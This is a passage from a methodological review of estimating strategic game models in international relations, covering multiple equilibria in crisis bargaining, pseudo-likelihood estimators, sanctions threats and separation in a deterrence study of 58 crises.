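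A smaller pair of regressions is more revealing. If traders do not care whether the government defends or devalues, their expected payoff from attacking does not depend on what they expect the government to do. The agent-error version of the game then reduces to two separate regressions, one for traders with only their own eight variables and one for the government. Those regressions have 18 coefficients. The full game has one more, the gap between the traders' two constants, so the entire case for strategic anticipation rests on that gap. It was not significant in the estimates by Bas and colleagues, who used agent error. The game is a sensible description of a currency crisis and its coefficients are easy to interpret, but these data offer no clear evidence that traders take the government's likely response into account. With only 88 attacks, they are also weak evidence that traders ignore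 it.

The two non-nested tests can also disagree on data like these. Consider an example that keeps the real totals of 7,240 months and 88 attacks but adds two invented warning signs of an attack. The narrow sign flags 362 months, which contain 50 of the attacks. The broad sign flags 2,896 months, which contain 75. The signs are assumed to overlap only as much as chance would produce, both among attacks and among quiet months. Each model uses one of the signs, and gives one probability of attack to flagged months and another to the rest.

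| | Narrow sign | Broad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack in flagged months | 13.8% | 2.6% |
| Chance of attack in other months | 0.55% | 0.30% |
| Correct predictions | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Log-likelihood | −380.8 | −436.6 |
| Months in which this model does better | 2,754 | 4,486 |

Neither model ever puts the chance of attack above one half, so both always predict "no attack" and are right no more often than a guess made without either sign. A model with a constant chance of attack has a log-likelihood of −475.5, lower than either model's, so both signs contain information, and the narrow one contains much more. Vuong's test favours the narrow sign, with a statistic of 3.2, but Clarke's test overwhelmingly favours the broad sign, which does better in 62% of months.

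The broad sign wins the count because of the quiet months that neither sign flags. In each of these more than four thousand months, it gives a 0.30% chance of attack and the narrow sign gives 0.55%, a negligible difference. The narrow sign's advantage comes mostly from the attacks, which are few, and the count weights each attack the same as a quiet month. A researcher interested in currency crises would want the narrow sign. Most conflict data also have few events and many quiet periods, so the good small-sample power that Clarke and Signorino found may not carry over to them, and it is worth checking which observations produce the result.

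### When a good fit is informative

All of these comparisons assume that a model could have fitted badly. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved that quantal response equilibrium with unrestricted disturbances can fit any behaviour in a single simultaneous-move game, even when the payoffs are known. They also discussed how additional assumptions could make the theory testable.

Analysts of field data have even more freedom, because they also estimate the payoffs. The 2,000 made-up disputes contain four independent frequencies, two for A's attacks and two for B's responses. The model has four payoffs to estimate, so it fits perfectly, and it would have fitted almost any other four frequencies just as well.

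The data can contradict the model once there are more kinds of dispute than its payoffs can fit. Suppose there is a third group, defenders with two allies, who stand firm 95% of the time. Matching that rate requires one more number in B's payoffs. A's payoffs stay the same, because A cares about allies only through B's response. The model therefore implies that A attacks these defenders 14% of the time, so it is wrong if A actually attacks 40% of them.

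An analyst can still make the model fit by letting the size of the disturbances differ between groups. If A's disturbances are 4.4 times as large when it faces defenders with two allies, the predicted attack rate rises to 40% and the fit is perfect again. This change could not explain an attack rate of 60%, because A must choose the better option, here holding back, more than half the time if the disturbances for both options have the same distribution. Letting the two distributions differ removes that limit.

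Fit is therefore informative only if the analyst restricts how the noise varies across disputes and which variables can enter each payoff. The simplest restriction gives the disturbances the same distribution in every dispute and for every move. Bas's model is looser because it lets the variance depend on a few measured variables, but it can still fit badly because a handful of coefficients must account for thousands of cases. When the payoffs are known, McKelvey and Palfrey's logit version of quantal response equilibrium is stricter than either. It has only one free parameter for a whole game, so its poor prediction for the first move of the centipede game counted against it.

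These restrictions can also affect which theory fits best, as Wand argued about signalling models. An analyst can check this by fitting each theory twice, once with disturbances on outcomes and once with disturbances on moves, and seeing whether the same theory fits best both times.

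## 2011 to 2021: games with more than one equilibrium

Maximum likelihood requires a model that gives one set of outcome probabilities for each set of payoffs. The deterrence game with independent disturbances always does this, because a researcher can calculate B's chance of standing firm without knowing anything about A.

The crisis game of Lewis and Schultz, in which A can threaten B and must fight or retreat if B resists, has no such starting point, because A's decision to threaten and B's response depend on each other. The computer has to search for a set of mutually consistent probabilities, and there might be more than one. Lewis and Schultz thought they had confirmed that there was always exactly one. Jo (2011), in *Nonuniqueness of the Equilibrium in Lewis and Schultz's Model*, showed that for some payoffs there are several.

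### One set of payoffs, three equilibria

The political scientists Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco later wrote software for this game, and its manual, *Estimate the Parameters of a Discrete Crisis-Bargaining Game* (2019), includes an example with payoffs of this kind. A's status quo and B's concession are worth 0. A gains 1 from a concession, and on average it loses 1.2 by retreating and 1.9 in a war. B gains 1 if A retreats and on average loses 2.9 in a war. Solving the game for these payoffs gives three equilibria:

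| B resists | A challenger would fight | A challenges | Status quo | Concession | A retreats | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31% | 99% | 1% | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| 59% | 24% | 38% | 62% | 15% | 17% | 5% |
| 81% | 21% | 21% | 79% | 4% | 13% | 3% |

In the top row, A expects B to concede, so nearly every government challenges, and 31% of them would fight if B resisted. War is so bad for B that this risk makes it concede three times out of four, as A expected. In the bottom row, A expects B to resist, so only governments that can tolerate retreat or war challenge. Retreat is more tolerable than war on average, so most of these challengers would back down, and the risk of war falls to 21%. At that lower risk, B resists four times out of five, again as A expected.

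Feedback of this kind requires A to prefer retreat to war on average (assuming that A wants the concession and B wants A to retreat). If A instead prefers war on average, the governments that still make challenges when they expect resistance are the ones more likely to fight, so B has less reason to resist and only one equilibrium is possible. Several equilibria can therefore occur only when audience costs, the penalty for backing down, are fairly low. In Lewis and Schultz's estimates for 1919 to 1931, an average challenger preferred war to retreat, which implies a single equilibrium for an average pair of states.

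The number of equilibria also depends on B's payoff from war. With the other payoffs as above, the game has three equilibria when that payoff is between about −2.95 and −2.75, and one otherwise. The range is narrow, but an analyst can have problems even when the true payoffs lie outside it.

### A likelihood that jumps

Suppose an analyst has records of 1,000 disputes between governments that behave as in the bottom row. Of these, 795 ended in the status quo, 38 in concessions, 132 in retreats and 35 in wars. At the true payoffs, the log-likelihood is about −690 with the probabilities in the bottom row, −790 with those in the middle row and −4,510 with those in the top row. All three calculations are correct, so these payoffs have no single likelihood.

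An ordinary program reports only the first equilibrium it finds. If it solves the game by repeating the calculation from a starting guess, a guess that B resists 50% of challenges leads to the 25% equilibrium, and a guess of 65% leads to the 81% equilibrium. A program that always starts from 50% therefore computes a log-likelihood of −4,510 for the true payoffs and rejects them.

If every other payoff is held at its true value and B's payoff from war rises above about −2.82, the same first guess leads to the equilibrium with frequent resistance, and the log-likelihood jumps to about −695. The log-likelihood falls again as the payoff rises further, so the program estimates −2.82, although the true value is −2.90. More data would not help, because the jump comes at the same place in a sample of any size. The usual standard errors would also be meaningless, because they assume the log-likelihood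 is smooth around its peak, and here it jumps. Jo's simulations also found that when the game had several equilibria, the estimates might not converge to the true values even as the number of observations grew.

Data from a game with a single equilibrium can cause the same trouble, because the program has to try many payoffs besides the true ones. Suppose B's true payoff from war is −2.7, at which the only equilibrium has B resisting 91% of challenges. For 1,000 typical disputes, the program's log-likelihood is −577 at the true value and −580 at −2.82. At −2.83, the program switches to an equilibrium in which almost everyone makes a challenge, and the log-likelihood falls to about −3,500. The local slope doesn't reveal this drop, so a routine that uses the slope to choose its next step may never cross it if it starts on the wrong side. The routine can instead fit the peaceful cases by making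 A's payoffs worse than they are.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2019), in *Estimating signaling games in international relations*, tested how much this matters. They simulated data from versions of the crisis game with one equilibrium and with several, using different sample sizes, and then tried to recover the payoffs. The techniques then in use frequently failed at every sample size, even when the true game had only one equilibrium. So an analyst can't dismiss the problem by showing that the estimated payoffs imply a unique equilibrium. The search for those payoffs may have gone wrong, and the estimates may describe a different game from the one that governments were playing.

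Economists have the same difficulty with games between firms. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) calculates the expected log-likelihood separately for each equilibrium, using 200 simulated markets. If the analyst always takes the highest of these curves, the maximum is at the true parameter value. An ordinary program follows whichever curve its default starting value leads to, but it would have to compare all the equilibria to find that maximum.

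### Using the observed probabilities

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco proposed three estimators that avoid re-solving the game at every step, and all three outperformed the existing methods in their simulations.

The simplest, pseudo-likelihood, relies on the fact that the records already show what B did. The analyst does not need to calculate how often B resists if the data can reveal it. The method works in two steps, like statistical backward induction:

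1. Estimate, for each dispute, the probability that B resists (p_R) and the probability that a challenger fights if B does (p_F), without using the game.
2. Put these estimates where the game's formulas call for one player's expectations about the other, and choose the payoffs that make the resulting likelihood largest.

In the crisis game, B resists with probability

p_R = Φ[W_B + G · (1 − p_F) / p_F],

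where W_B is B's average payoff from war and G is its payoff if A retreats. If G is known to be 1, an analyst can solve this for W_B directly. In the bottom row of the table, B resists 81% of challenges and 21% of challengers would fight. The normal curve turns 81% into 0.89, the fraction (1 − p_F) / p_F is 3.79, and the difference is −2.90. In the top row, the same calculation is −0.67 − 2.23, which is also −2.90. Records from either equilibrium lead to the correct payoff, and the likelihood no longer jumps, because the expectations stay fixed while the program tries different payoffs.

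The method assumes that disputes with the same measured variables come from the same equilibrium. If half the disputes came from the equilibrium in the top row and half from the one in the bottom row, the analyst would see B resisting 35% of challenges and 27% of resisted challengers fighting. These averages describe neither group, and they would lead the analyst to estimate a war payoff of about −3.1.

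Errors in the first step can also be large. A thousand disputes from the bottom row contain only about 167 in which B resisted, so an estimate of p_F from those cases has a standard error of about three percentage points. If it comes out at 24% instead of 21%, the estimate of W_B is −2.28 instead of −2.90. Assuming the right shape for the relationship can reduce the error, but assuming the wrong one adds bias. The manual therefore recommends a flexible first step, and its default is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Trees can follow abrupt changes in behaviour that a smooth regression would blur, such as a switch between equilibria when some variable passes a threshold.

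The second step's standard errors need correcting, as in statistical backward induction, and the software can do this by repeating the first step on resampled data.

### Repeating the second step

The nested pseudo-likelihood method uses the estimated payoffs to improve the first-step probabilities. After fitting the payoffs, the program computes how often B would resist and A would fight, given those payoffs and the current probabilities. It puts these new probabilities into the likelihood, fits the payoffs again and repeats. By default it stops when nothing changes by more than one ten-millionth, or after 25 rounds. If it converges, the final probabilities are an equilibrium at the final payoffs, which the two-step method does not guarantee. The result also depends less on the quality of the random forest, but the model may have to be fitted up to 25 times.

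However, the updating can move away from the equilibrium that produced the data. For example, suppose the payoffs are those in the table and the governments are in the middle row, where B resists 59% of challenges. If the first step gives an estimate of 62%, one round of updating raises it to about 63%, and further rounds raise it to 81%. An estimate of 58% falls to 25%. The method therefore assumes that the data come from an equilibrium that is stable under this kind of updating. This may not be very restrictive in politics, since governments that adjusted to each other's recent behaviour would also move away from the middle row.

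*Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (2019) explains that the iterated method reliably converges to the maximum likelihood estimate when a single decision maker faces a sequence of choices. In dynamic games between several players, the method can lose both its efficiency and its convergence, and the paper proposes an alternative sequence of estimates that restores them. These games unfold over many periods, but the trouble in the crisis game has the same origin, because each player's behaviour depends on the other's.

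### Adding the equilibrium as a constraint

The third estimator is maximum likelihood itself, written as a different computing problem. An ordinary program proposes payoffs, solves for B's probability of resisting, and then evaluates the likelihood. The constrained version treats the payoffs and the probabilities as unknowns of the same kind, and looks for the combination that

maximises Σ ln Pr(observed outcome, given the payoffs and p_R)

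subject to p_R = Φ[W_B + G · (1 − p_F) / p_F] in every dispute.

Here p_F is a function of A's payoffs and p_R. The constraint has to hold only at the end of the search, so the program never has to pick an equilibrium from a starting guess. If several values of p_R satisfy the constraint, the program can keep the one that makes the records most probable. For the 1,000 disputes above, that value is in the bottom row, with a log-likelihood of −690. The optimiser can still stop at a local maximum, so the starting values matter.

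The constrained estimator allows pairs of states with the same measured variables to be in different equilibria, but it requires several observations of each game. If it could fit a separate equilibrium to each of the 1,000 disputes based on how that dispute ended, it would assign every quiet case to the bottom row and every concession, retreat and war to the top row. The log-likelihood would rise to about −520, far above the −690 of the process that generated the data. An analyst can prevent this by assuming that some group of observations, such as all those between two states in one decade, shares an equilibrium.

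The constrained estimator becomes harder to compute as the number of games grows, because each game adds an unknown and a constraint. In larger models, computing it has been impractical. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of research on competition between firms, notes that the estimator has all the standard properties of maximum likelihood, but found no empirical application that had computed it for a dynamic game with multiple equilibria. The crisis game is much easier, because p_R is a single number for each game and the other probabilities follow from it.

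Of the three estimators, the constrained one makes the fullest use of the data, and the two-step one is the simplest to run. The two-step estimator depends on a good first step, which is a serious weakness in a small data set because conflicts and threats are rare and B's response is visible only after a challenge.

### Threats of economic sanctions

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco applied their methods to economic sanctions, which fit the crisis game well. The sender of the threat is player A, the target is player B, and imposing the sanctions takes the place of war.

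Whang, McLean and Kuberski (2013), in *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats*, had already used a strategic model to compare two explanations of why such threats succeed. In the informational explanation, the target is unsure whether the sender is serious, and the threat reveals the sender's resolve. In the coercive explanation, the target gives way because it depends on the economic relationship more than the sender does, and the sender can exploit this. They found robust support for the coercive explanation and no evidence for the informational one. Their estimator built on Whang's, which allows more learning than the Lewis and Schultz model. This matters for the negative result, since a model that hardly lets the target learn could not have supported the informational explanation.

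Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021) returned to the question in *Success of economic sanctions threats*. They considered a third explanation alongside these two, that a public threat commits the sender, which is close to the idea of audience costs.

The data that Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco distribute with their software cover 1970 to 2000 and come mainly from the Threat and Imposition of Sanctions project. Each row covers one sender state and one target state in one decade, and counts how often each of the four outcomes occurred. Variables such as trade dependence, alliances and the ratio of military capabilities have a single value for the whole decade. This gives the constrained estimator the repeated observations it needs, but it requires assuming that the two states play the same game, in the same equilibrium, for ten years. A change of government in year five would violate this assumption.

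Their main result is a U-shaped relation between audience costs and how likely leaders are to threaten sanctions. Leaders who face almost no audience costs for backing down make many threats, leaders with moderate costs make fewer, and leaders with high costs make many again. Existing methods did not show this pattern in the same data.

The crisis game itself can produce such a curve. In an earlier example with invented payoffs, A's chance of challenging fell and then rose as the penalty for retreating increased. With no penalty, A can bluff freely even if B always resists. With a moderate penalty, B still usually resists and a bluffer who retreats is worse off, so A challenges less often. With a high penalty, A would rarely retreat after challenging, so B concedes more often and a challenge becomes attractive again.

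Invented numbers give the same U shape, so the shape is at least partly a property of the game. The sanctions data help establish whether real senders have payoffs that produce it, and where on the curve they are. The data contain no direct measure of audience costs. In the manual's example, the analyst takes one pair of states in one decade, raises the constant in the sender's payoff for backing down (from −6 to 0, in 25 steps), and plots the predicted chance of a threat with everything else fixed. Comparing actual leaders would require knowing which of them faced higher audience costs.

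If the result is right, it casts doubt on a common type of test. Suppose that democratic leaders have higher audience costs than autocrats. Whether they threaten sanctions more or less often then depends on where the two groups fall on the U, so under the same theory a regression of threats on democracy could find a positive effect, a negative one or none.

The estimates also depend on which variables enter which payoffs. The specification in the manual has 20 coefficients. A target's democracy score affects only its own payoff when sanctions are imposed, while a sender's score affects its payoffs from the status quo, from imposing sanctions and from backing down. The sender's anticipated cost of imposing sanctions appears in its payoff from a concession but not in its payoff from imposing them. The reverse would be more natural, since a sender that wins a concession never incurs that cost,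 and it would be worth checking whether the U-shape remains after the change.

### *sigInt* and the problem of prediction

The R package *sigInt* offers the two-step and iterated estimators but not the constrained one. The user writes seven formulas, one for each payoff that can vary in the model, and the program stops with an error if a variable appears in all of one player's payoffs. Later maintenance appears to have been minor, since the current version, 0.2.0, dates from December 2019. According to R Observatory's *sigInt* (2019) page, the package still passes all 14 automatic checks on the main R archive and had about 2,000 downloads in a year. Many downloads of R packages are automated, so the count is a poor measure of how many researchers use it. No other package in the archive builds on it, according to R Package Scholar.

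Besides estimating payoffs, *sigInt* can search for every equilibrium that a set of payoffs allows. This is useful for prediction because the same payoffs can allow more than one equilibrium. The search checks 10,000 possible values of p_R by default, and according to the manual, a coarser search is more likely to miss equilibria.

If a new alliance raised B's average payoff from war from −2.9 to −2.7 and the other payoffs in the table stayed the same, the game would have only one equilibrium, in which A challenges 17% of the time and 3% of disputes end in war. If the two states had been in the equilibrium in the table's top row, the alliance would cut challenges from 99% to 17% and wars from 8% to 3%. If they had been in the bottom row, challenges would fall only from 21% to 17%, and the rate of war would barely change. An analyst can tell these cases apart by how often A challenged before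 the alliance.

The effect of the opposite change is harder to forecast. If B loses the ally and its payoff from war falls from −2.7 to −2.9, all three rows of the table are equilibria. The records from before the change all come from the single equilibrium that existed then, so they don't show which of the three would follow. The analyst could assume that governments stay as close as possible to their old behaviour, which would put them in the bottom row. That is plausible for a small change, but the game doesn't imply it, and the estimated payoffs can't support or contradict it.

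## 2006 to 2023: deterrence estimates and perfect prediction

The deterrence game's likelihood never jumps the way the crisis game's can, but in a small sample it may keep rising indefinitely as an estimate grows. This problem occurred in a study of 58 crises that Signorino and Tarar published in 2006, which Signorino and two co-authors re-examined in 2023.

### Fifty-eight crises

The data come from Huth and Russett and cover 1885 to 1983. In each crisis, an attacker threatened another state's protégé, and that state, the defender, answered with a threat of its own. The attacker then carried out its threat in 24 cases and held back in 34. After an attack, the defender either fought or abandoned the protégé. These crises fit the deterrence game, except that the status quo now means the attacker held back after both sides had made threats.

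Signorino and Tarar assumed private information, with an independent normal disturbance of variance 1 on each payoff. They specified the payoffs as follows:

- The attacker's payoff from the status quo depends on whether the defender matched its military preparations ("tit-for-tat"), whether the defender bargained firmly but flexibly, whether the attacker was a democracy, and the year.
- The attacker's payoff from a concession is a constant.
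- The attacker's payoff from war depends on whether the defender had nuclear weapons and an alliance with the protégé, on the share of the protégé's arms that the defender supplied, and on three ratios of military strength. These compare troops on the spot, forces that each side could mobilise quickly, and long-term military and industrial capacity.
- The defender's payoff from war depends on the same variables apart from long-term capacity. It also depends on the defender's trade with the protégé, on whether its last crisis with this attacker ended in stalemate, and on whether it was a democracy.
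- The defender's payoff from a concession is zero.

Including the constants, the model has 21 coefficients. Trade, stalemate and the defender's democracy can affect the attacker's choice only through its forecast of the defender's response. This restriction is doubtful for stalemate, since an unresolved dispute presumably matters to both sides.

Variables that were not statistically significant were also dropped. Choosing variables this way makes the remaining ones look more significant than they are, regardless of the estimator used.

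### What the 2006 estimates implied

Nuclear weapons made defenders more willing to fight and attackers less willing to face a war, so they always helped deterrence but did not always prevent war. When the attacker's forces were twice as strong as the other side's, a defender's nuclear capability raised the estimated chance of war from 2% to 99%, because the defender would now fight and the attacker would attack anyway.

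An alliance or trade with the protégé made the defender more likely to fight, while arms transfers made it less likely. Oddly, an alliance also raised the attacker's estimated payoff from war. Signorino and Tarar suspected a selection effect, since a state that threatens an ally of a strong defender has probably already accepted the risk of war. Their model starts after both sides have made threats, so this estimate may reflect which crises began rather than the attacker's payoffs.

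The results contradict much of the earlier work. Huth found in 1988 that alliances, long-term capacity, nuclear weapons, arms transfers and trade did not reliably affect whether deterrence succeeded, but Signorino and Tarar found that all five did. Huth and Russett found in 1984 that economic ties mattered but alliances and nuclear weapons did not. In a 1988 follow-up on the 24 attacks, they concluded that nuclear weapons, arms transfers, trade and the local balance of forces did not influence the defender's response, whereas Signorino and Tarar found that all four did.

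These differences aren't all due to the strategic model. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* had already reported an ordinary logit of the same 58 crises, with different control variables, in which alliances, arms transfers and trade all had significant effects on deterrence. Fearon also showed that Huth's estimate for nuclear weapons was fairly large but imprecise, because only 15 of the 58 defenders had them. After 1945, deterrence worked in 12 of the 15 crises with a nuclear defender and 2 of the 9 without one.

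Fearon explained that gap by selection too. Nuclear defenders mostly faced probes of distant and doubtful interests, and only one of the 15 shared a border with its protégé, compared with five of the nine other defenders. He also suggested that arms transfers might go with a refusal to fight because they can be a less demanding substitute for a serious commitment. Portugal, for example, had supplied many of the arms in Goa but did not fight India for it in 1961.

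Researchers also disagreed about which crises belonged in the sample. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein wanted to exclude many of Huth and Russett's cases because the threats in them were not very credible. Fearon (2002) pointed out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that if attackers choose their targets strategically, leaving out those cases should raise the rate of deterrence failure, and it did.

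Signorino and Tarar also applied their estimates to particular crises. In 1937 Japan matched the Soviet troops on the border of Manchukuo, its puppet state in north-east China, and the Soviets withdrew. In 1938 Japan sent half as many troops as the Soviets, and fighting followed. The other variables were almost the same in both years. Signorino and Tarar refitted the model without these two cases, and it correctly predicted deterrence in 1937 and gave war in 1938 a probability of 97%. For the Berlin blockade of 1948, they estimated that without nuclear weapons the United States would almost certainly have surrendered the city.

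The model gave the highest probability to the actual outcome in 54 of the 58 crises (93.1%) and correctly predicted 56 of the 58 decisions to attack or hold back. Always guessing "no attack" would have been right in 34 of the 58. With so many coefficients and so few cases, such a good fit is a reason for suspicion.

### A likelihood without a peak

Suppose 20 defenders have been attacked. All ten with an ally stood firm, and so did five of the ten without one. A logit of their responses has a constant and a weight on having an ally. The constant is 0 because half of the defenders without an ally stood firm. The table shows what happens as the weight increases.

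| Weight on having an ally | Log-likelihood | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8.2008 | 1.2 |
| 5 | −6.9986 | 3.9 |
| 10 | −6.9319 | 47 |
| 20 | −6.9315 | about 7,000 |

A bigger weight always fits slightly better, because it moves the predicted chance that allied defenders stand firm closer to the 100% in the data. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore infinite. Statisticians call this separation, or perfect prediction. It can also happen when only a combination of variables predicts the outcome perfectly.

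Separation can occur even when the true effect is finite. If allied defenders stand firm 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that all ten in a sample of ten will do so. More data would eventually include an allied defender that backed down, and the estimate would become finite.

Software usually returns a finite number anyway. An optimiser stops and reports success when another step would improve the log-likelihood by less than a small amount, which soon happens in the table. Programs for ordinary logit sometimes warn the user or drop the variable, but analysts of strategic models often write the likelihood by hand and use a general-purpose optimiser, which has no such check. The number the optimiser returns depends mostly on its algorithm and stopping rule.

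The standard error is also a poor guide, because it is large when the likelihood is almost flat around the estimate, as it is here. The usual significance test, the Wald test, divides the estimate by its standard error. At a weight of 10 this gives 0.2, which looks like no evidence of an effect. Rainey (2023) showed in *Hypothesis Tests under Separation* that the Wald test can never reject the hypothesis of no effect for a separating variable if the software is precise enough. He recommended the likelihood ratio test, which compares the fit with and without the variable. In the example, the log-likelihood without the variable is −11.25, and the likelihood ratio test gives a p-value of 0.003.

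### From the defender's payoffs to the attacker's

In a strategic model, separation in the defender's response also affects the attacker's estimated payoffs. Suppose the true probability of standing firm is 90% for defenders with an ally and 50% for others, and the attacker values a concession at 2 and war at −2. Its expected payoff from attacking is then −1.6 against an allied defender and 0 against any other. If every allied defender in the sample stood firm, their fitted probability of standing firm is 100%, and the analyst takes −1.6 to be the attacker's payoff from war. The expected payoff of 0 against other defenders then implies a payoff of 1.6 from a concession. Both estimates are a fifth too small in magnitude.

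The error can be much larger. If the attacker valued a concession at 10, its expected payoff from attacking an allied defender would be −0.8. The analyst would report that as its payoff from war, although the true value is still −2. The fitted model leaves out the attacker's reason for taking the risk, which is a 10% chance of a large gain.

Crisman-Cox and colleagues measured this effect in simulations using statistical backward induction (SBI), which estimates the defender's payoffs first. One of the attacker's weights had a true value of −2.5, but its average estimate was −3.05. Crisman-Cox, Gasparyan and Signorino (2022) report in the *Supplementary Materials* to that article that using the defender's true probabilities changed the average to −2.80 and roughly halved the spread of the estimates. They attribute nearly all of the trouble to the defender's probabilities, but on these figures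 more than half of the bias remains when those probabilities are exactly right.

### Checking with a linear programme

Analysts often look for estimates that are too large to believe, but this is hard to judge in a strategic model, where the size of the noise can vary from case to case. Crisman-Cox and colleagues recommend a check that Kjell Konis developed in a 2007 thesis. For a yes-or-no outcome, let w be a case's row of variables, and let s be 1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if not. The computer looks for weights γ that

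maximise Σ s · (w · γ)

subject to s · (w · γ) ≥ 0 in every case.

If the two outcomes overlap, only weights of zero satisfy all the constraints. If some combination of variables separates them, the sum has no upper limit. In the example with 20 defenders, a weight of 1 on having an ally and 0 on the constant satisfies every constraint and gives a sum of 10, and raising the first weight to 1,000 gives 10,000. When the programme finds no finite maximum, the data are separated.

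Because the attacker's columns depend on the defender's estimated probability of standing firm, the authors suggest five checks:

1. Check the defender's variables against its response, using only the cases with an attack.
2. Check the attacker's columns, built as in SBI, against its decision.
3. After estimation, check all the columns together against each of the three outcomes in turn, which makes three more checks.

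In the 58 crises, every check except the one on the attacker's decision found separation. In David Leblang's data on currency attacks, none of the five checks found any, and correcting for separation hardly changed the estimates.

In the supplementary simulations, dropping the variable that causes separation, as Stata's logit and probit commands do, was worse than leaving the problem alone. When the dropped variable was correlated with the others, two of the remaining four estimates had the wrong sign with every estimator tested. Even when it was unrelated to them, the overall error was no lower than with the worst uncorrected method.

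### Penalties for large estimates

The alternative is to add a penalty to the log-likelihood that grows as estimates move away from zero. From a Bayesian point of view, the penalty is a prior belief that huge effects are rare. Crisman-Cox and colleagues considered three:

- The Jeffreys penalty, which David Firth introduced to reduce bias in small samples, adds ½ ln det I, where I is the information matrix, a measure of how much the data reveal about all the weights together.
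- The Cauchy penalty subtracts ln(1 + (b/2.5)²) for each weight b.
- The log-F penalty adds b/2 − ln(1 + e^b) for each weight.

The log-F penalty subtracts about half a point from the log-likelihood for each unit added to an already large weight. In the example, raising the weight from 10 to 20 improves the fit by less than a thousandth of a point, far less than the penalty. The penalised estimate is about 2.9, which implies that allied defenders stand firm about 96% of the time, instead of always.

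The simulation tested the penalties on 5,000 samples of 500 disputes each, and the reported results cover the samples with separation in the defender's response. About 90% of disputes ended in the status quo, so each sample had only about 50 attacks from which to estimate the defender's payoffs. The table compares SBI with full-information maximum likelihood (FIML). Overall error is the root-mean-squared error across all four weights in the model.

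| Estimator | Defender's weight (true value 4) | Attacker's weight (true value −2.5) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBI, no penalty | 9.28 | −3.05 | 5.73 |
| FIML, no penalty | 7.04 | −3.19 | 4.33 |
| SBI, Jeffreys | 3.90 | −2.59 | 1.37 |
| FIML, Jeffreys | 3.90 | −2.46 | 0.99 |
| FIML, Cauchy | 4.27 | −2.49 | 0.93 |
| FIML, log-F | 4.03 | −2.43 | 0.76 |

Without a penalty, SBI and FIML differ so much mostly because their default algorithms stop at different points, neither of which is a real maximum. The two unpenalised methods never found the defender's weight significantly different from zero, while all the penalised methods did in practically every sample.

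The log-F average of 4.03 is so close to the true value partly because that value was set at 4. Once the data are separated, a true weight of 8 would produce samples much like those from a true weight of 4, and the penalised estimate would be about the same for both. In the supplementary simulations with 50 disputes and a true weight of 3, the penalised estimates averaged between 3.57 and 3.85. These were far closer to the true weight than the uncorrected averages of 7.23 and 9.51, but the penalty largely determined them. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, had already warned that the Jeffreys penalty often adds too much information, which makes estimates smaller and confidence intervals narrower.

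Penalties can also make predicted probabilities worse. For defenders that lacked the separating variable, the average error in the predicted chance of standing firm was −0.009 with ordinary FIML and 0.022 with the log-F penalty. For defenders that had the variable, the penalty reduced the average error from 0.017 to 0.003. Across both groups, the typical size of the error barely changed (0.055 and 0.053), so in this simulation the penalty mostly improved the estimated payoffs. Crisman-Cox and colleagues advise more research on this trade-off before analysts use penalties in samples without separation.

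The R package *games2*, by Signorino and Crisman-Cox, implements all three penalties for FIML. Existing logit and probit software can fit the penalised version of SBI.

### The 58 crises again

The Jeffreys penalty did not work with FIML on the crisis data because it was undefined at many of the values the optimiser tried. Crisman-Cox and colleagues therefore used the log-F penalty for FIML and the Jeffreys penalty for SBI. SBI without a penalty was so unstable that they discarded bootstrap results beyond ±50 to get usable averages. The table shows some of the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

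| | FIML, no penalty | FIML, log-F | SBI, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defender's payoff from war* | | | |
| Nuclear weapons | 6.64 (2.62) | 2.41 (1.10) | 0.13 (1.74) |
| Alliance | 13.39 (7.61) | 1.64 (1.59) | 2.39 (1.86) |
| Arms transfers | −1.75 (0.86) | −0.29 (0.23) | −0.38 (0.24) |
| Trade | 4.85 (2.55) | 0.90 (0.54) | 0.71 (0.41) |
| Past stalemate | 8.40 (4.21) | 1.38 (1.12) | 1.79 (1.18) |
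| Democratic defender | 5.93 (2.86) | 1.08 (0.87) | −0.02 (1.05) |
| *Attacker's payoff from war* | | | |
| Nuclear weapons | −9.13 (5.00) | −0.99 (1.47) | −0.90 (1.95) |
| Alliance | 12.62 (5.23) | 2.53 (1.37) | 1.31 (1.10) |
| *Attacker's payoff from the status quo* | | | |
| Tit-for-tat | 17.27 (7.22) | 2.47 (1.04) | 1.40 (0.62) |
| Democratic attacker | 15.75 (8.60) | 0.52 (1.57) | −0.65 (0.93) |

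The first column nearly reproduces the 2006 results. Its alliance estimate of 13.39 does not give the best fit. When this weight was fixed at a series of values and everything else was refitted, the fit was better beyond 20 than at 13. Other estimates were just as hard to believe. The weight on the year, −0.35, implies that an attacker's payoff from the status quo fell by about 34 between 1885 and 1983, although the noise in each payoff has a standard deviation of 1. With the log-F penalty, the fall is about 3.

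The authors singled out three findings about defenders, concerning nuclear weapons, arms transfers and past stalemates. Only the nuclear weapons finding remained significant at the 5% level in the penalised FIML estimates. Their text says arms imports make the defender more likely to help, but the coefficient is negative in every column. Alliances and trade had not reached the 5% level in 2006 either, when Signorino and Tarar used cut-offs of 8% and 2%.

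Even the nuclear result depends on the method and nearly disappears in the penalised SBI estimates. Among the explanatory variables, only tit-for-tat is significant in both penalised columns. Huth had already reported, using an ordinary probit, that matching the attacker's moves helps deterrence.

The penalties also change the forecasts. The next table gives the chance of war with and without a nuclear defender in three reference cases from the 2006 study. The cases differ in arms transfers and trade as well as military strength. The penalised figures were calculated by putting rounded coefficients into the game's formulas, so they may be off by several percentage points.

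| Strength of the defender's side relative to the attacker | 2006 estimates: no nuclear weapons | 2006 estimates: nuclear weapons | Log-F: no nuclear weapons | Log-F: nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2% | 99% | 27% | 65% |
| Three quarters | 96% | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| One and a quarter | 24% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

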